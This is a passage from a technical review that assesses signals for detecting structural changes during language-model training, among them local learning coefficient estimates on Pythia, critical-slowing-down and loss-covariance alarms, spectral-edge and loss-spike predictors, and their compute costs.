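Other forms of compression gave mixed results. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones generally became harder as the LLC rose, but in Pythia-6.9B the difficulty levelled off late in the range. Models with higher LLC estimates mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to each parameter. The pattern was less clear when the noise had the same absolute size for every parameter, probably because the parameters changed in size during training.

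### Comparing geometry with a circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues provide the most direct test in a pretrained language model. They found the bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B without using any geometric measure. Its 26 components encode the tokens, track which brackets are open, retrieve the type needed next, select the closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. They then measured the local geometry around all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints.

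Pythia-1B learned the task gradually and reached only about 60% accuracy. There was no abrupt event to detect, so the study tested whether the geometry around a component changes when the component's importance changes. Importance here means the change in the model's predictions when the component's output is removed.

Near a checkpoint, the loss rises roughly quadratically in every direction, as in the earlier example of *aw*². The LLC estimate behaves like a sum of curvatures when localisation is strong relative to *n*β, and like a count of constrained directions, each adding about one half, when it is weak. Ji and colleagues calculated both directly from the curvature, without SGLD.

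The table gives correlations between changes from one checkpoint to the next, with controls for loss, training step and weight size. Each figure is the median over the 144 components.

| Measure of a component's geometry | Correlation with its own importance | Correlation with the model-wide median importance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of curvatures | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
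| Curvature when scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The first row shows the model-wide trend described earlier, but the sum of curvatures does contain some information about individual components. Pairing a component's curvature with the importance of another component chosen at random lowered the correlation to 0.26, and for 82% of components, curvature matched their own importance better than that of most other components. Even so, the curvature curves of different components are very similar, with a median pairwise correlation of 0.91.

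The reason is that a change in one component's reading is often due to changes elsewhere in the network. In a further experiment, the researchers built hybrid models that combined parameters from two checkpoints, and used them to divide each change in a component's curvature among its causes. The component's own parameters accounted for 21% of the total, the parts of the network before it for 35%, and the rest of the network, mostly the layers after it, for 44%.

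The count of constrained directions is more specific to each component and closer to what the LLC is meant to measure. But its correlation with importance was weakest where it mattered most, at 0.09 for the 26 components inside the circuit compared with 0.47 for the 118 outside it. As a circuit component became more important, its effect mostly grew along directions that the data already constrained. This growth raises the sum of curvatures but not the count.

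The count also has no natural value, because it never levelled off as the ratio of *n*β to γ increased. Over much of the range tested, it roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase in the ratio. Any curve of counts therefore depends on the researcher's cutoff between constrained and unconstrained directions.

Scaling a component's output gave by far the best results. This is to be expected because removing the output is the same as scaling it to zero, so the measure is a small-scale version of the intervention whose effect it predicts. It could be a practical way to monitor known components, though it provides little information about the LLC.

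None of these measures handled redundancy well. The eight attention heads in the first layer can partly compensate for one another, so removing all of them together does much more damage than the separate removals would suggest. Changes in the sum of their curvatures correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate effects, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing them together. A developer who monitors components one at a time could miss a circuit that several of them share.

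### How far SGLD moves the parameters

Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD on every component at every checkpoint. They examined five components and the full model at four checkpoints to see whether the sampled models were still usefully close to the checkpoint. By the end of a chain, the weights had typically moved by 4.8 times their usual size. None of the 48 chains ended in the region where the model's predictions were roughly unchanged.

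For the full model at the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 nats to an average of 10.6 along the chain. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. The estimate therefore compared the trained model with models that had lost almost everything it had learned.

If the sampled models all have about the same high loss, *C*, the estimate becomes *n*β × (*C* − loss at the checkpoint), and the LLC curve is the loss curve turned upside down. Over the 154 checkpoints, the full-model estimate had a correlation of about −0.99 with the loss. The match was looser from step 2,000 onwards, so the estimates contained some other information, but a developer looking at the whole curve would have learned little that the loss didn't already show.

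Changing the settings did not solve the problem. With the standard settings of a widely used library, the weights moved by about three or seven times their usual size, depending on the step size. With the smaller steps, the chains trained the model on the sampled data, and nearly all the estimates were negative. Localisation strong enough to keep the weights close to the checkpoint left the loss with almost no influence on the draws.

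These experiments used plain SGLD on bracket strings, whereas Urdshals and colleagues used RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD on ordinary text, but the size of their estimates suggests a similar problem. With *n*β = 30, an LLC estimate of 150 means that the sampled models' average loss was 5 nats higher than the checkpoint's. A Pythia model with 5 nats of extra loss predicts text very badly. Some of the smooth rise in the Pythia curves could therefore reflect the checkpoints' falling loss.

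The SGLD estimates for individual components followed slow trends but not the timing of changes. The researchers compared them with a probe that measured how well the model represented the distance to the last unclosed bracket. With controls for loss, step and weight size, the correlation across checkpoints was 0.46, but the correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was 0.02.

Within the region where predictions stayed almost the same, the loss was very close to quadratic. Effects beyond curvature made up about 0.03% of the estimate at the strongest setting the researchers checked. Flatness like that of *w*⁴, one of the main theoretical reasons for preferring the LLC to curvature, hardly mattered there. This doesn't contradict the regression transformer results, where the researchers compared the LLC with total and maximum curvature. A count of constrained directions can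 change when neither of those does.

### From brackets to natural text

For the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues used a more careful sampler, which starts each chain near the checkpoint and accepts or rejects every proposed move. Components with higher LLC estimates tended to be more important for bracket matching, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 for brackets in natural text. Among attention heads alone, it was slightly negative.

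The natural-text result is based on 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings. The researchers had also identified the circuit only on artificial strings, and the model may handle brackets differently in ordinary prose or code. Even so, the drop suggests that a correspondence found on a synthetic task may not hold on the text a model is trained on.

Two reasonable ways of setting up the estimator also led to quite different conclusions about natural text. In the main comparison, the sampler moved each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. With noise of the same absolute size for all weights, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The second version also used a different overall amount of noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the noise was scaled across weights.

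### A critique from a toy model

A 2026 blog post reports a test in a much simpler setting. The network compresses several features, most of which are zero in any given example, into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. In the textbook case, training plateaus, and then the effective rank of the weight matrix jumps from about 1.81 to 2.00 as the network starts to fully use both dimensions.

Only about a quarter of 20 runs with different seeds had a clean plateau and jump. In those runs, the local learning coefficient (LLC) was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. It did not detect the emergence of the features themselves, which happened much earlier, around step 700.

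The post then examined a setting in which features are active more often. The network there learned exactly two features, one for each dimension, and made no such jump, but its LLC drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting. The post concludes that drift in the LLC mostly reflects the general course of training and is not a reliable sign of circuit formation.

This is a reasonable objection to treating any movement of the curve as structural change. It is a weaker objection to the boundary procedure, which uses plateaus rather than the total distance the estimate travels. Some change also occurs in the quiet setting, since a network that goes from random weights to representing two features has changed how it computes its outputs, even if its rank never jumps. Changing how often features are active also changes the data and the loss, so the size of the drift may not be comparable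 between the two settings.

Hoogland and colleagues make the strongest argument for the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is that it requires only the loss, while most measures of progress towards a particular circuit require researchers to know how the circuit works. The LLC could therefore reveal a change that nobody thought to measure, and researchers could then work out what it was. For example, a test on typical prompts would have missed the regression transformer's growing weakness on large inputs.

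An open-ended alarm is useful only if enough of its warnings lead researchers to actual changes. The unexplained divisions of LM5 are hard to classify as successes or false alarms, because researchers haven't found a change that accounts for them and can't rule out every possible one. A fairer test would fix the procedure in advance, apply it to new runs, and have researchers examine both the stretches it marks and randomly chosen stretches without knowing which is which. If they found more changes in the marked stretches, that would show the LLC is useful, and no one would have to prove that the rest of training contained no changes.

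## Signals meant to move before a change, and how alarms are tested

Most of the indicators covered so far move while a structural change is under way. A signal that moved earlier would give developers time to save extra checkpoints or pause the run. Several proposed early signals draw on critical slowing down, which researchers have long studied in ecosystems, the climate and epileptic seizures.

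### Critical slowing down

As some systems approach a sudden shift, they recover more slowly from small disturbances. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026), which applies this idea to electricity networks, lists the usual symptoms as rising variance and a stronger correlation between successive measurements.

A simple model shows why the two go together. Let *x* be a system's distance from its resting point. At each step the system loses a fraction *k* of that distance and receives a random push with variance 1:

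*x*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *k*)*x*ₜ + push.

The correlation between successive values is then 1 − *k*, and the variance settles at 1/(1 − (1 − *k*)²).

| *k* | Steps to halve a disturbance | Correlation between successive values | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.90 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.99 | 50 |

In plain gradient descent near a minimum, *k* is the learning rate multiplied by the curvature of the loss. If the loss becomes flatter in some direction, the parameters move further from the minimum in that direction and take longer to return.

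A scheduled cut in the learning rate also lowers *k* and so strengthens the correlation. But it also shrinks the random pushes, and the net effect is lower variance. Developers who log both the correlation and the variance could tell the two cases apart, at least with plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale every update, which makes the comparison less clear.

### Why some changes give no warning

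The loss *x*⁴/4 − *x*²/2 − *hx* has two valleys when *h* is small, one near *x* = −1 and the other near *x* = 1. Suppose a model sits in the left valley while *h* slowly rises from zero, which makes the right valley deeper. The curvature at the bottom of the left valley falls from 2 at *h* = 0 to about 0.2 at *h* = 0.38, then reaches zero at *h* ≈ 0.385, where the valley disappears.

A model that stays in the left valley until then will show critical slowing down, even though its final jump is abrupt. But if noise knocks it over the ridge while *h* is still close to zero, the valley will have hardly flattened, and there will be nothing to detect beforehand.

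*Entropy Collapse* (2025) states as a general rule that first-order transitions, in which a system jumps between separate states, show no critical slowing down. The rule fits jumps caused by noise, but not jumps that happen because the valley vanishes. Warning signals also work inconsistently in other fields. *Interpretable early warnings using machine learning in an online game-experiment* (2026) studied thousands of drawings on Reddit's shared canvas r/place, where one drawing can rapidly replace another, and combined several signals instead of relying on one.

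Nobody knows in advance which case applies to a circuit forming in a language model. The theory also assumes a system that fluctuates around a resting point, whereas a model in training is always changing.

### Losses that begin to move together

Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, propose a signal that requires only the losses on a fixed set of reference examples:

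1. Record the loss on each of *n* reference examples at regular intervals.
2. Keep a sliding window of the most recent recordings.
3. Compute the covariance of every pair of examples over the window. It is positive if their losses rise and fall together, and negative if one rises while the other falls.
4. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the resulting matrix. Each is the variance of one pattern of joint movement.

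They then compute two statistics from the eigenvalues. The spectral heat capacity is their variance, the average of (λᵢ − λ̄)², where λ̄ is the mean eigenvalue. The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², estimates how many patterns share the movement.

If the losses on three reference examples fluctuate independently, with eigenvalues 1, 1 and 1, the spectral heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 3. If the eigenvalues are instead 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the total variance is the same but nearly all of it belongs to one pattern. The spectral heat capacity is then (1.8² + 0.9² + 0.9²)/3 = 1.62, and the participation ratio is 9/7.86, or about 1.15.

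Losses on individual examples can show that the parameters are wandering even when the average loss does not. Near a minimum of the average, a small shift in the parameters may raise the loss on one example by 0.1 nats and lower it on another by the same amount. The average stays the same, but the changes show up in the covariance matrix of the losses, whose largest eigenvalue grows as the parameters wander further.

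Hennick and Corlouer prove that the spectral heat capacity gives early warning of second-order transitions, in which the landscape flattens gradually. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue also shows which examples are moving together, so researchers can read those examples for clues about what is changing.

The spectral heat capacity can also rise without any new coordination between examples. It equals λ̄²(*n*/PR − 1), where PR is the participation ratio, so it depends on the overall size of the fluctuations. If every fluctuation doubles, the eigenvalues quadruple and the spectral heat capacity rises 16-fold, while the participation ratio stays the same. A smaller batch size could enlarge the fluctuations in this way.

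Steady learning can also lower the participation ratio. Suppose the losses on 100 examples fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats. Over a long window, the participation ratio is close to 100. If every loss also falls steadily by 0.1 nats during the window, the shared decline dominates the matrix, and the participation ratio drops to about 2. Developers could subtract the trend within each window first, but a skill that the model learns gradually might still look much like one that appears suddenly.

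### What the four tests cover

Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on deep linear networks, the formation of induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment. All four are known events that researchers can reproduce and date before they look for the signal. Such tests can show that the signal moves near a real change, but not how often it would move during months of ordinary training.

The choice of reference examples also determines which changes the signal can detect. If no example repeats an earlier phrase, the formation of induction heads will hardly affect the covariances. A random sample is enough for modular addition, which is a single task, but for a general language model it may contain too few examples of a rare skill. Grouping loss trajectories has the same problem.

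Suppose five of 1,000 reference tokens depend on such a skill. If their losses move together with variance *v*, they contribute an eigenvalue of about 5*v*. A fluctuation shared by all 1,000 tokens contributes 10*v* even if its variance on each token is only *v*/100. Separate matrices for different kinds of text would give a clearer signal, but developers would first have to choose the kinds.

### The spectral edge

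In *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026), Xu looks for early signals in the parameter updates. The method takes the differences between successive checkpoints over a window and finds the main directions of movement. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … measure the amount of movement along each direction. The spectral edge is the largest ratio between neighbouring values. For singular values of 10, 8, 2 and 1.8, the ratios are 1.25, 4 and 1.1, so the edge is 4 and lies between the second and third directions. Xu treats the directions before the edge as coherent learning and the rest as noise.

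On small algorithmic tasks, Xu found that this gap collapsed 600 to 1,700 steps before grokking. In modular arithmetic, for example, the gap collapsed at step 1,400 and the model grokked at step 3,100.

The results for language models are harder to interpret. Xu trained models with 51 and 124 million parameters, saved checkpoints every 200 steps, and looked for the time shift at which the edge ratio correlated most strongly with validation loss.

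| Model | Differences in the window | Correlation | What appears to move first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51M | 10 | −0.74 | validation loss, by 200 steps |
| 51M | 15 | −0.09 | validation loss, by 400 steps |
| 51M | 20 | −0.55 | spectral edge, by 200 steps |
| 51M | 25 | −0.15 | spectral edge, by 800 steps |
| 124M | 10 | 0.87 | validation loss, by 200 steps |
| 124M | 20 | 0.80 | neither |
| 124M | 30 | 0.88 | spectral edge, by 400 steps |

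Lengthening the window turned a lagging signal into a leading one in both models. Xu attributes this to the longer history in each measurement. But if each value is dated by the last checkpoint in its window, a longer window only adds older data, which can reduce noise but can't reveal an event earlier. If each value is dated by the first checkpoint, the apparent lead comes from including later data. Either way, the switch from lagging to leading is poor evidence that the signal would have given a warning during the run.

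The analysis also left many choices open. In the larger model, Xu picked the ratio that best matched the loss for each window, so the table shows σ₃/σ₄ for the shortest window and σ₁/σ₂ for the other two. Xu also subtracted a cubic curve fitted to the whole series, which is impossible during training. A second test checked whether past values of one series helped to predict the other. At 20 differences, the evidence was stronger that the edge predicted the loss, but at 30 it was stronger that the loss predicted the edge, contrary to the last row of the table.

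The edge responded within 200 to 400 steps when the 124M model switched to different training text. But the validation loss dropped from 3.29 to 3.16 at the same point, and the learning rate schedule changed too. Xu acknowledges that, at this scale, the edge has no practical advantage over validation loss.

Theory doesn't provide an alarm threshold either. In the later *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026), Xu concludes that the classical threshold for separating signal from noise is vacuous when a model has about 100 million parameters and the window holds about ten updates. Developers would have to set an alarm threshold based on earlier runs.

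### Predicting instability

Researchers also try to predict loss spikes, which are sharp temporary jumps in the loss, and loss explosions, from which a run doesn't recover. Both are distinct from the formation of new structure. A spike can occur without a new circuit forming, and induction heads form without a spike, so an alarm that predicts spikes well may be useless for detecting circuits.

Spikes are easier to study because the loss shows when they happen. *K2-V2* (2025) compares each loss with the median over a trailing window of about 1% of the run, and counts a spike when a score based on the difference exceeds 5. Most of that model's spikes came in the first 40% of training, so an alarm that simply goes off more often early in a run would appear to predict spikes better than chance.

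*K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, reports that the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) gives little warning of spikes, although it is the obvious candidate for a warning signal.

*Transport Instability Coordinates for Early-Warning Tests of Training Loss Spikes* (2026) measures how strongly the next update could disturb the model. At each measured step, the method freezes the optimiser's state, draws several small batches and makes a trial update with each. It records how far each update moves the activations on fixed reference examples and how the loss on those examples changes, then discards the update. The statistics include the total size of the movement, how far it concentrates in a few directions, and how much of it affects the loss.

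These statistics feed a hazard model, which estimates the probability of a spike within a set period after each measurement. The researchers compared methods at the same fixed false-alert budget, so none could catch more spikes just by issuing more alerts. In transformers trained close to the highest stable learning rate, the new statistics predicted spikes better than elapsed time, loss trends, gradient norms or update size.

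Spikes should be rarer in a normal run, so a smaller share of any alarm's alerts would be correct. Suppose an alarm sounds in 80% of the periods before a spike and 5% of all others. Then 80% of its alerts are correct if one period in five precedes a spike, but only 14% are if one in 100 does.

The researchers also audited the 410-million-parameter PolyPythias runs, two of which were already known to be outliers. Several of their statistics grew in the outlier periods, and different statistics grew in different periods. This may help diagnose what went wrong, but the audit doesn't test the alarm, because the researchers already knew where to look.

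### Spectral Alignment

In *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) monitor individual weight matrices. Each matrix amplifies one input direction more than any other. Spectral Alignment is the cosine similarity between that direction and the activation vector entering the layer, computed for each input in a batch. In a healthy layer, the values should be positive for some inputs and negative for others.

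If nearly all the values have the same sign, the layer is pushing almost every input the same way. The researchers argue that training then strengthens the amplification, which enlarges the activations and gradients until the loss explodes. Their derivation uses a simple network without attention and assumes the inputs already line up closely with the amplified direction.

They tested the idea on two loss explosions they caused deliberately. The first was in a 12-layer GPT-2 model, using a low-precision version of attention with a known fault. The alignment values became one-sided by around step 6,600, and an abnormal rise in the strength of one layer's attention weights became visible around step 8,000. The loss exploded around step 11,000, about 4,400 steps, or 2.3 billion tokens, after the alignment values showed the problem. The second was in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters,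 where a learning rate five times that of a stable run made the loss explode around step 647.

The signal in GPT-2 has a long lead time, but Qiu and colleagues chose the layer after seeing its weights grow abnormally. A developer monitoring a live run would have to watch many matrices, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. A single stable run for comparison isn't enough to show how often healthy layers become one-sided.

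Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability*, also introduced faults on purpose, in low-precision attention, the learning rate or both, so they knew exactly when each problem began. Their monitors reacted thousands of steps before the loss diverged, while loss and gradient norms still looked normal. Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, instead score the risk from a single pass through the untrained model. Developers could use this score to reject a risky configuration, but not to predict when trouble will start.

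### A fixed alarm on new grokking runs

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, give an unusually complete account of an alarm's failures. They trained small transformers on modular addition and recorded the log-probability of the correct answer on 100 fixed training examples. They summarised these values by 19 percentiles at each step, then fitted a linear rule for how the percentiles changed within each window. The residual measures how badly the rule fits those changes, and it is large when the model's answers stop changing in a simple, regular way.

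The main alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two successive windows. The researchers fixed this rule before applying it to runs with new seeds. Five of these runs grokked and twelve did not. The researchers dated grokking from the step where test accuracy passed 99%.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms in other runs | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
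| above 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| above 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| above 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The median lead of 1,068 steps is less impressive given the rule's false alarms. Ten alarms placed at random among the 17 runs would hit at least four of the five grokking runs 28% of the time. The 95% interval for the median lead is wide, from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule produced almost no alarms and detected no grokking.

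The residual nevertheless ranked the new runs well, with an AUROC of 0.93. A high AUROC shows that some threshold would have separated most of these runs, but developers have to choose the threshold before they see the results.

A much simpler measure, the total size of the parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on a related set of runs. But the runs used different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters, so parameter size may mainly have reflected the amount of weight decay. Parameter size didn't help with timing, since it triggered no alarms in a test where the residual caught three quarters of the grokking runs.

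Wang and colleagues also halved the learning rate whenever the alarm sounded. This did not reliably make grokking happen earlier, and one run in ten failed, whereas none did when they halved the rate at fixed or random times.

### What a fair alarm test requires

Before looking at the test runs, researchers have to set every part of the alarm, including the reference examples, the layer, the window length, the direction of change and the threshold. In the spectral-edge study, the window length alone determined whether the signal seemed to lead or lag.

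A warning signal must be calculated only from past data. In a replay, researchers can meet this condition by feeding in the checkpoints in order and dating each value by the last checkpoint used. Smoothing, trend removal and the baseline must also use only past data. The procedure for drawing LLC stage boundaries would not meet this condition, because its smoothing uses later checkpoints.

The test should also include quiet periods, when no structural change occurs, preferably ones that resemble the real event. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) found a way to split modular-arithmetic data so that the model fits its training examples but never generalises. An alarm for grokking should stay silent in such a run. For language models, quiet periods should include planned changes in learning rate, batch size and data.

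False alarms are easier to judge per run than per step. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation...*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) tested two spike alarms on small transformers, with thresholds set on separate runs. Both gave 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. At that rate, a developer would get about 35 during a Pythia run of 143,000 steps.

In their comparison, an alarm that estimated how many dimensions the recent loss history occupied caught 22 of 23 spikes. A simple baseline caught all 23 by measuring how rough the loss curve was, using the size of step-to-step changes relative to the overall variation. In a separate experiment, Karlov and Kravatskiy set an alarm's threshold on a small image classifier, then used it on a larger one. The alarm went off every time they froze most of the network but missed pruning and cuts in the learning rate, so a threshold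 that works on a small trial run may not suit the main one.

Lead times also need a baseline, because an alarm that sounds at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead but provides no information. Researchers could compare each alarm with one that sounds equally often at random times, and count only warnings that fall within a period before the change whose length is fixed in advance.

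Several seeds are necessary because runs differ by chance, but even ten give only a rough false-alarm rate. PolyPythias has ten runs at 410 million parameters, eight stable and two unstable. If an alarm stayed silent in all eight stable runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31% per run, at 95% confidence. Two unstable runs are too few to estimate what fraction of failures it would catch.

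## What the indicators cost at scale

Testing an alarm on many runs, with a measurement every few hundred steps, is practical only if each measurement takes little compute. For most indicators, a measurement takes about as much compute as one training step, and often far less. But an LLC estimate takes more compute than ten training steps, and the result can arrive hours after the checkpoint it describes.

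### Counting operations

A forward pass through a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* arithmetic operations per token, because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradients takes about 4*N* more, so training takes about 6*N* per token. This count leaves out the comparisons between positions inside attention, which add 4 to 8% for Pythia-6.9B at its full context of 2,048 tokens.

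One training step of Pythia-6.9B covers about 2.1 million tokens and takes about 8.7 × 10¹⁶ operations. Because the parameter count cancels out, the compute for a measurement, in training steps, is the number of tokens it uses divided by 2.1 million if it needs gradients, or by 6.3 million if it needs only forward passes.

Measuring the loss on one million held-out tokens takes as much compute as 0.16 of a training step. Doing this at all 154 checkpoints takes as much as about 25 steps, or 0.02% of the 143,000-step run. Measuring every 100 steps would add 0.16% to the run's compute.

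To estimate the LLC of Pythia-6.9B, Urdshals and colleagues ran four chains of 100 updates, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each batch. This requires computing gradients on 26.2 million tokens, as many as in 12.5 training steps. Computing the loss at the checkpoint itself takes eight more batches, which add less than a tenth of a step. Estimates at all 154 checkpoints would take as much compute as about 1,900 training steps, or 1.3% of the run.

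### Running times

Each of these estimates took about 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU, so 154 would take about 540 GPU-hours. Training the model took 33,500 GPU-hours on older A100s, according to Biderman and colleagues. The estimates would therefore take 1.6% as many GPU-hours as training, compared with 1.3% by operation count. This understates the difference, because an H200's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic is about three times an A100's. By operation count, one estimate is equivalent to 12.5 training steps, which take 2.9 A100-hours at the pace of the original run. An H200 working at the same fraction of its rated speed would need a little under an hour, so the estimate took almost four times as long as expected from the operation count.

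Urdshals and colleagues don't break down the 3.5 hours, but limited memory is a likely cause. The sampler stores the current parameters, the original ones, the gradients and the running averages for RMSProp, which take about 110 of the GPU's 141 GB as 32-bit numbers. The rest has to hold the activations for the gradient calculation and the model's scores for about 50,000 possible next tokens at each position. For a full batch, the scores alone would take about 13 GB. The program may have to split the batch into small pieces, or discard activations and recompute them. Recomputing them adds at most 2*N* operations per token.

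The software may also contribute, because Urdshals and colleagues built theirs on TransformerLens, a library for inspecting a model's internals that is not designed for maximum speed. The random noise probably adds little time, since each update took about 31 seconds and an H200 can read and write all the stored parameters several times in under a second.

When a model writes out its answers, the run also takes longer than expected from the operation count. The model produces one token at a time, and the GPU has to read every parameter for each token, so much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity goes unused unless it handles many prompts together. Scoring prepared answers avoids this because the model processes all their tokens at once.

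### The indicators compared

The table gives the compute needed for one measurement on Pythia-6.9B. The sizes of the spectrum and LLC measurements come from published studies, and the others are illustrative.

| Indicator | One measurement | Training steps | Model gradients | Extra memory | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss slices | 1 million tokens | 0.16 | no | almost none | no, but someone must define the slices |
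| Behavioural snapshot | 1,000 prompts with two answers each, 250 tokens per combination | 0.08 | no | almost none | right and wrong answers |
| Linear probes | 240 sentence pairs, 20 tokens per sentence, all layers | 0.002 | no | 0.13 GB | a label for every sentence |
| Activation spectrum | 15,000 sequences of 512 tokens, last layer | 1.2 | no | 0.25 GB | no |
| Loss covariance | one recording of 1,000 examples, 512 tokens each | 0.08 | no | a few MB | no |
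| LLC | 26.2 million tokens | 12.5 | yes | about 83 GB | no |

The compute needed for a single reading can be a misleading guide to the total. The loss covariance, for example, needs a whole window of recordings. Recording the losses every ten steps would use 0.8% of the run's compute, more than half of what 154 LLC estimates would use.

The spectrum takes more compute to calculate for wider models. Effective rank can't exceed the number of reference texts, so a model with four times as many dimensions may need about four times as many texts. The measured compute is still modest. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024), a study of small Pythia models, reports that collecting activations for all its analyses took about 24 GPU-hours.

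The main resource probes require is human labour. Reblitz-Richardson curated the 200 compositional moral pairs by hand and rewrote them over about five rounds to make the two sentences in each pair similar enough. Developers can reuse such a set throughout a run and on later models.

### Sampling settings and separate components

The LLC figures exclude the search for sampler settings. Urdshals and colleagues needed different step sizes for different model sizes, from 0.001 for Pythia-14M down to 0.000003 for Pythia-6.9B. Trying five step sizes and four temperatures on three checkpoints would take 60 estimates, equivalent to 750 training steps by operation count, or 210 hours on an H200. Lau and colleagues found that the search did not significantly affect their overall compute, but their networks were much smaller. In a live run, a developer might also have to repeat the search if the settings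 stopped working.

Most LLC studies have run many more updates per estimate than the Pythia study did. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), for example, did so in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, which tracks a small transformer as it switches from a general solution to a memorised one.

| Study | Parameters | Chains × updates | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
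| Hoogland and colleagues | about 3 million | 20 × 200 | about 200 A100-hours for all checkpoints |
| Carroll and colleagues | 2.65 million | 8 × 4,000 | about 1 TPU-hour per training run |
| Urdshals and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 4 × 100 | about 3.5 H200-hours per checkpoint |

With 4,000 updates per estimate and the same batch size as in the first row, each Pythia-6.9B checkpoint would take as much compute as 125 training steps, and 154 checkpoints would take 13% as much as the full training run. With the 50,000 updates that Hitchcock and Hoogland used on deep linear networks, the total would be 1.7 times the compute used to train the model.

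Developers can save some of this compute by running fewer chains, as Hoogland and colleagues did for their additional runs, which took about two TPU-hours each. They also, at no extra compute, gave the chains the same batches and random noise at every checkpoint, so less of the difference between neighbouring estimates came from chance.

If every chain stops too early, repeated estimates can agree closely and still be too low. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that, with 500 updates per estimate, the standard deviation across five repeats was under 5% of the mean at three checkpoints of a small model. That agreement alone doesn't show that 500 updates were enough.

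Estimating a separate LLC curve for every component takes far more compute. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and one MLP, which makes 1,056 components. Updating only one component saves some of the gradient computation, but every update still needs a forward pass. Even at 2*N* operations per token, a third of the usual amount, estimating the curves for all components at 154 checkpoints with the settings above would take almost five times as much compute as the training run.

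The output-scaling measure that Ji and colleagues found most closely tracks each component's importance needs much less compute. It compares the model's normal predictions with those it makes when a component's output is slightly larger and slightly smaller, so it needs no gradients. On 10,000 tokens, two forward passes for each of the 1,056 components would take about as much compute as 3.4 training steps. However, Ji and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic, which is many times slower than the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Lower precision might lose the small differences between predictions.

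### Where to run the measurement

Logging inside the training step adds the least computation, because the program already computes the loss on every token in the batch, the gradients and, in a mixture-of-experts model, the routing. If each document is labeled by source, the program can average the loss for each source with hardly any extra computation. Most pretraining text appears only once, so the loss on a new batch is close to a held-out loss.

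The text changes at every step, which adds noise to the measured loss. A source that supplies 0.5% of Pythia's tokens contributes about 10,500 tokens per step. If we assume single-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the random error in the source's mean loss is about 0.03 nats per step, or 0.003 nats after averaging over 100 steps. These averages would show a change of 0.01 nats but blur its timing.

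Developers also have to choose in advance what to log. Storing the activation vectors from every layer of Pythia-6.9B for a single training step would take about 550 GB, so the training program has to reduce them to summary statistics during the run. Anyone who later wanted a different statistic would have to compute it from saved checkpoints.

Pausing the run lets developers use fixed reference examples and act on the result before training continues. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on 128 GPUs, which works out to about 6.6 seconds per step. Computing the loss on one million tokens would take about a second at the same efficiency. But if starting the evaluation took 30 seconds, the pause would last as long as four or five training steps, nearly 30 times as long as the measurement. Keeping the evaluation program loaded would avoid most of that delay.

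An LLC estimate would in principle take 82 seconds on the same cluster, but it would take longer in practice because each update depends on the previous one and only the four chains can run in parallel. Together, the chains process 128 sequences at a time, only one per GPU.

The third option is to copy the parameters to spare machines and compute the indicators there while training continues. This suits the LLC, whose sampler needs its own copy of the model anyway. The training run loses only the time it takes to make the copy, but the results come later.

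### Measurement delay

An estimate takes 3.5 hours on one H200, but Pythia-6.9B trained for 1,000 steps, the interval between regular checkpoints, in about 1.8 hours. Running an estimate at every regular checkpoint would therefore require a second GPU. Each result would still arrive 3.5 hours after its checkpoint, by which time the model would have trained for another 1,900 steps, or 4 billion tokens. The induction window that Olsson and colleagues observed lasted about 2.5 billion tokens. If Pythia changed on the same schedule, an estimate started at the beginning of the window would finish after the window had ended.

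Running the four chains on separate GPUs could cut the delay to roughly an hour without changing the total compute. Adding more GPUs after that helps less, because each chain's updates have to run in order.

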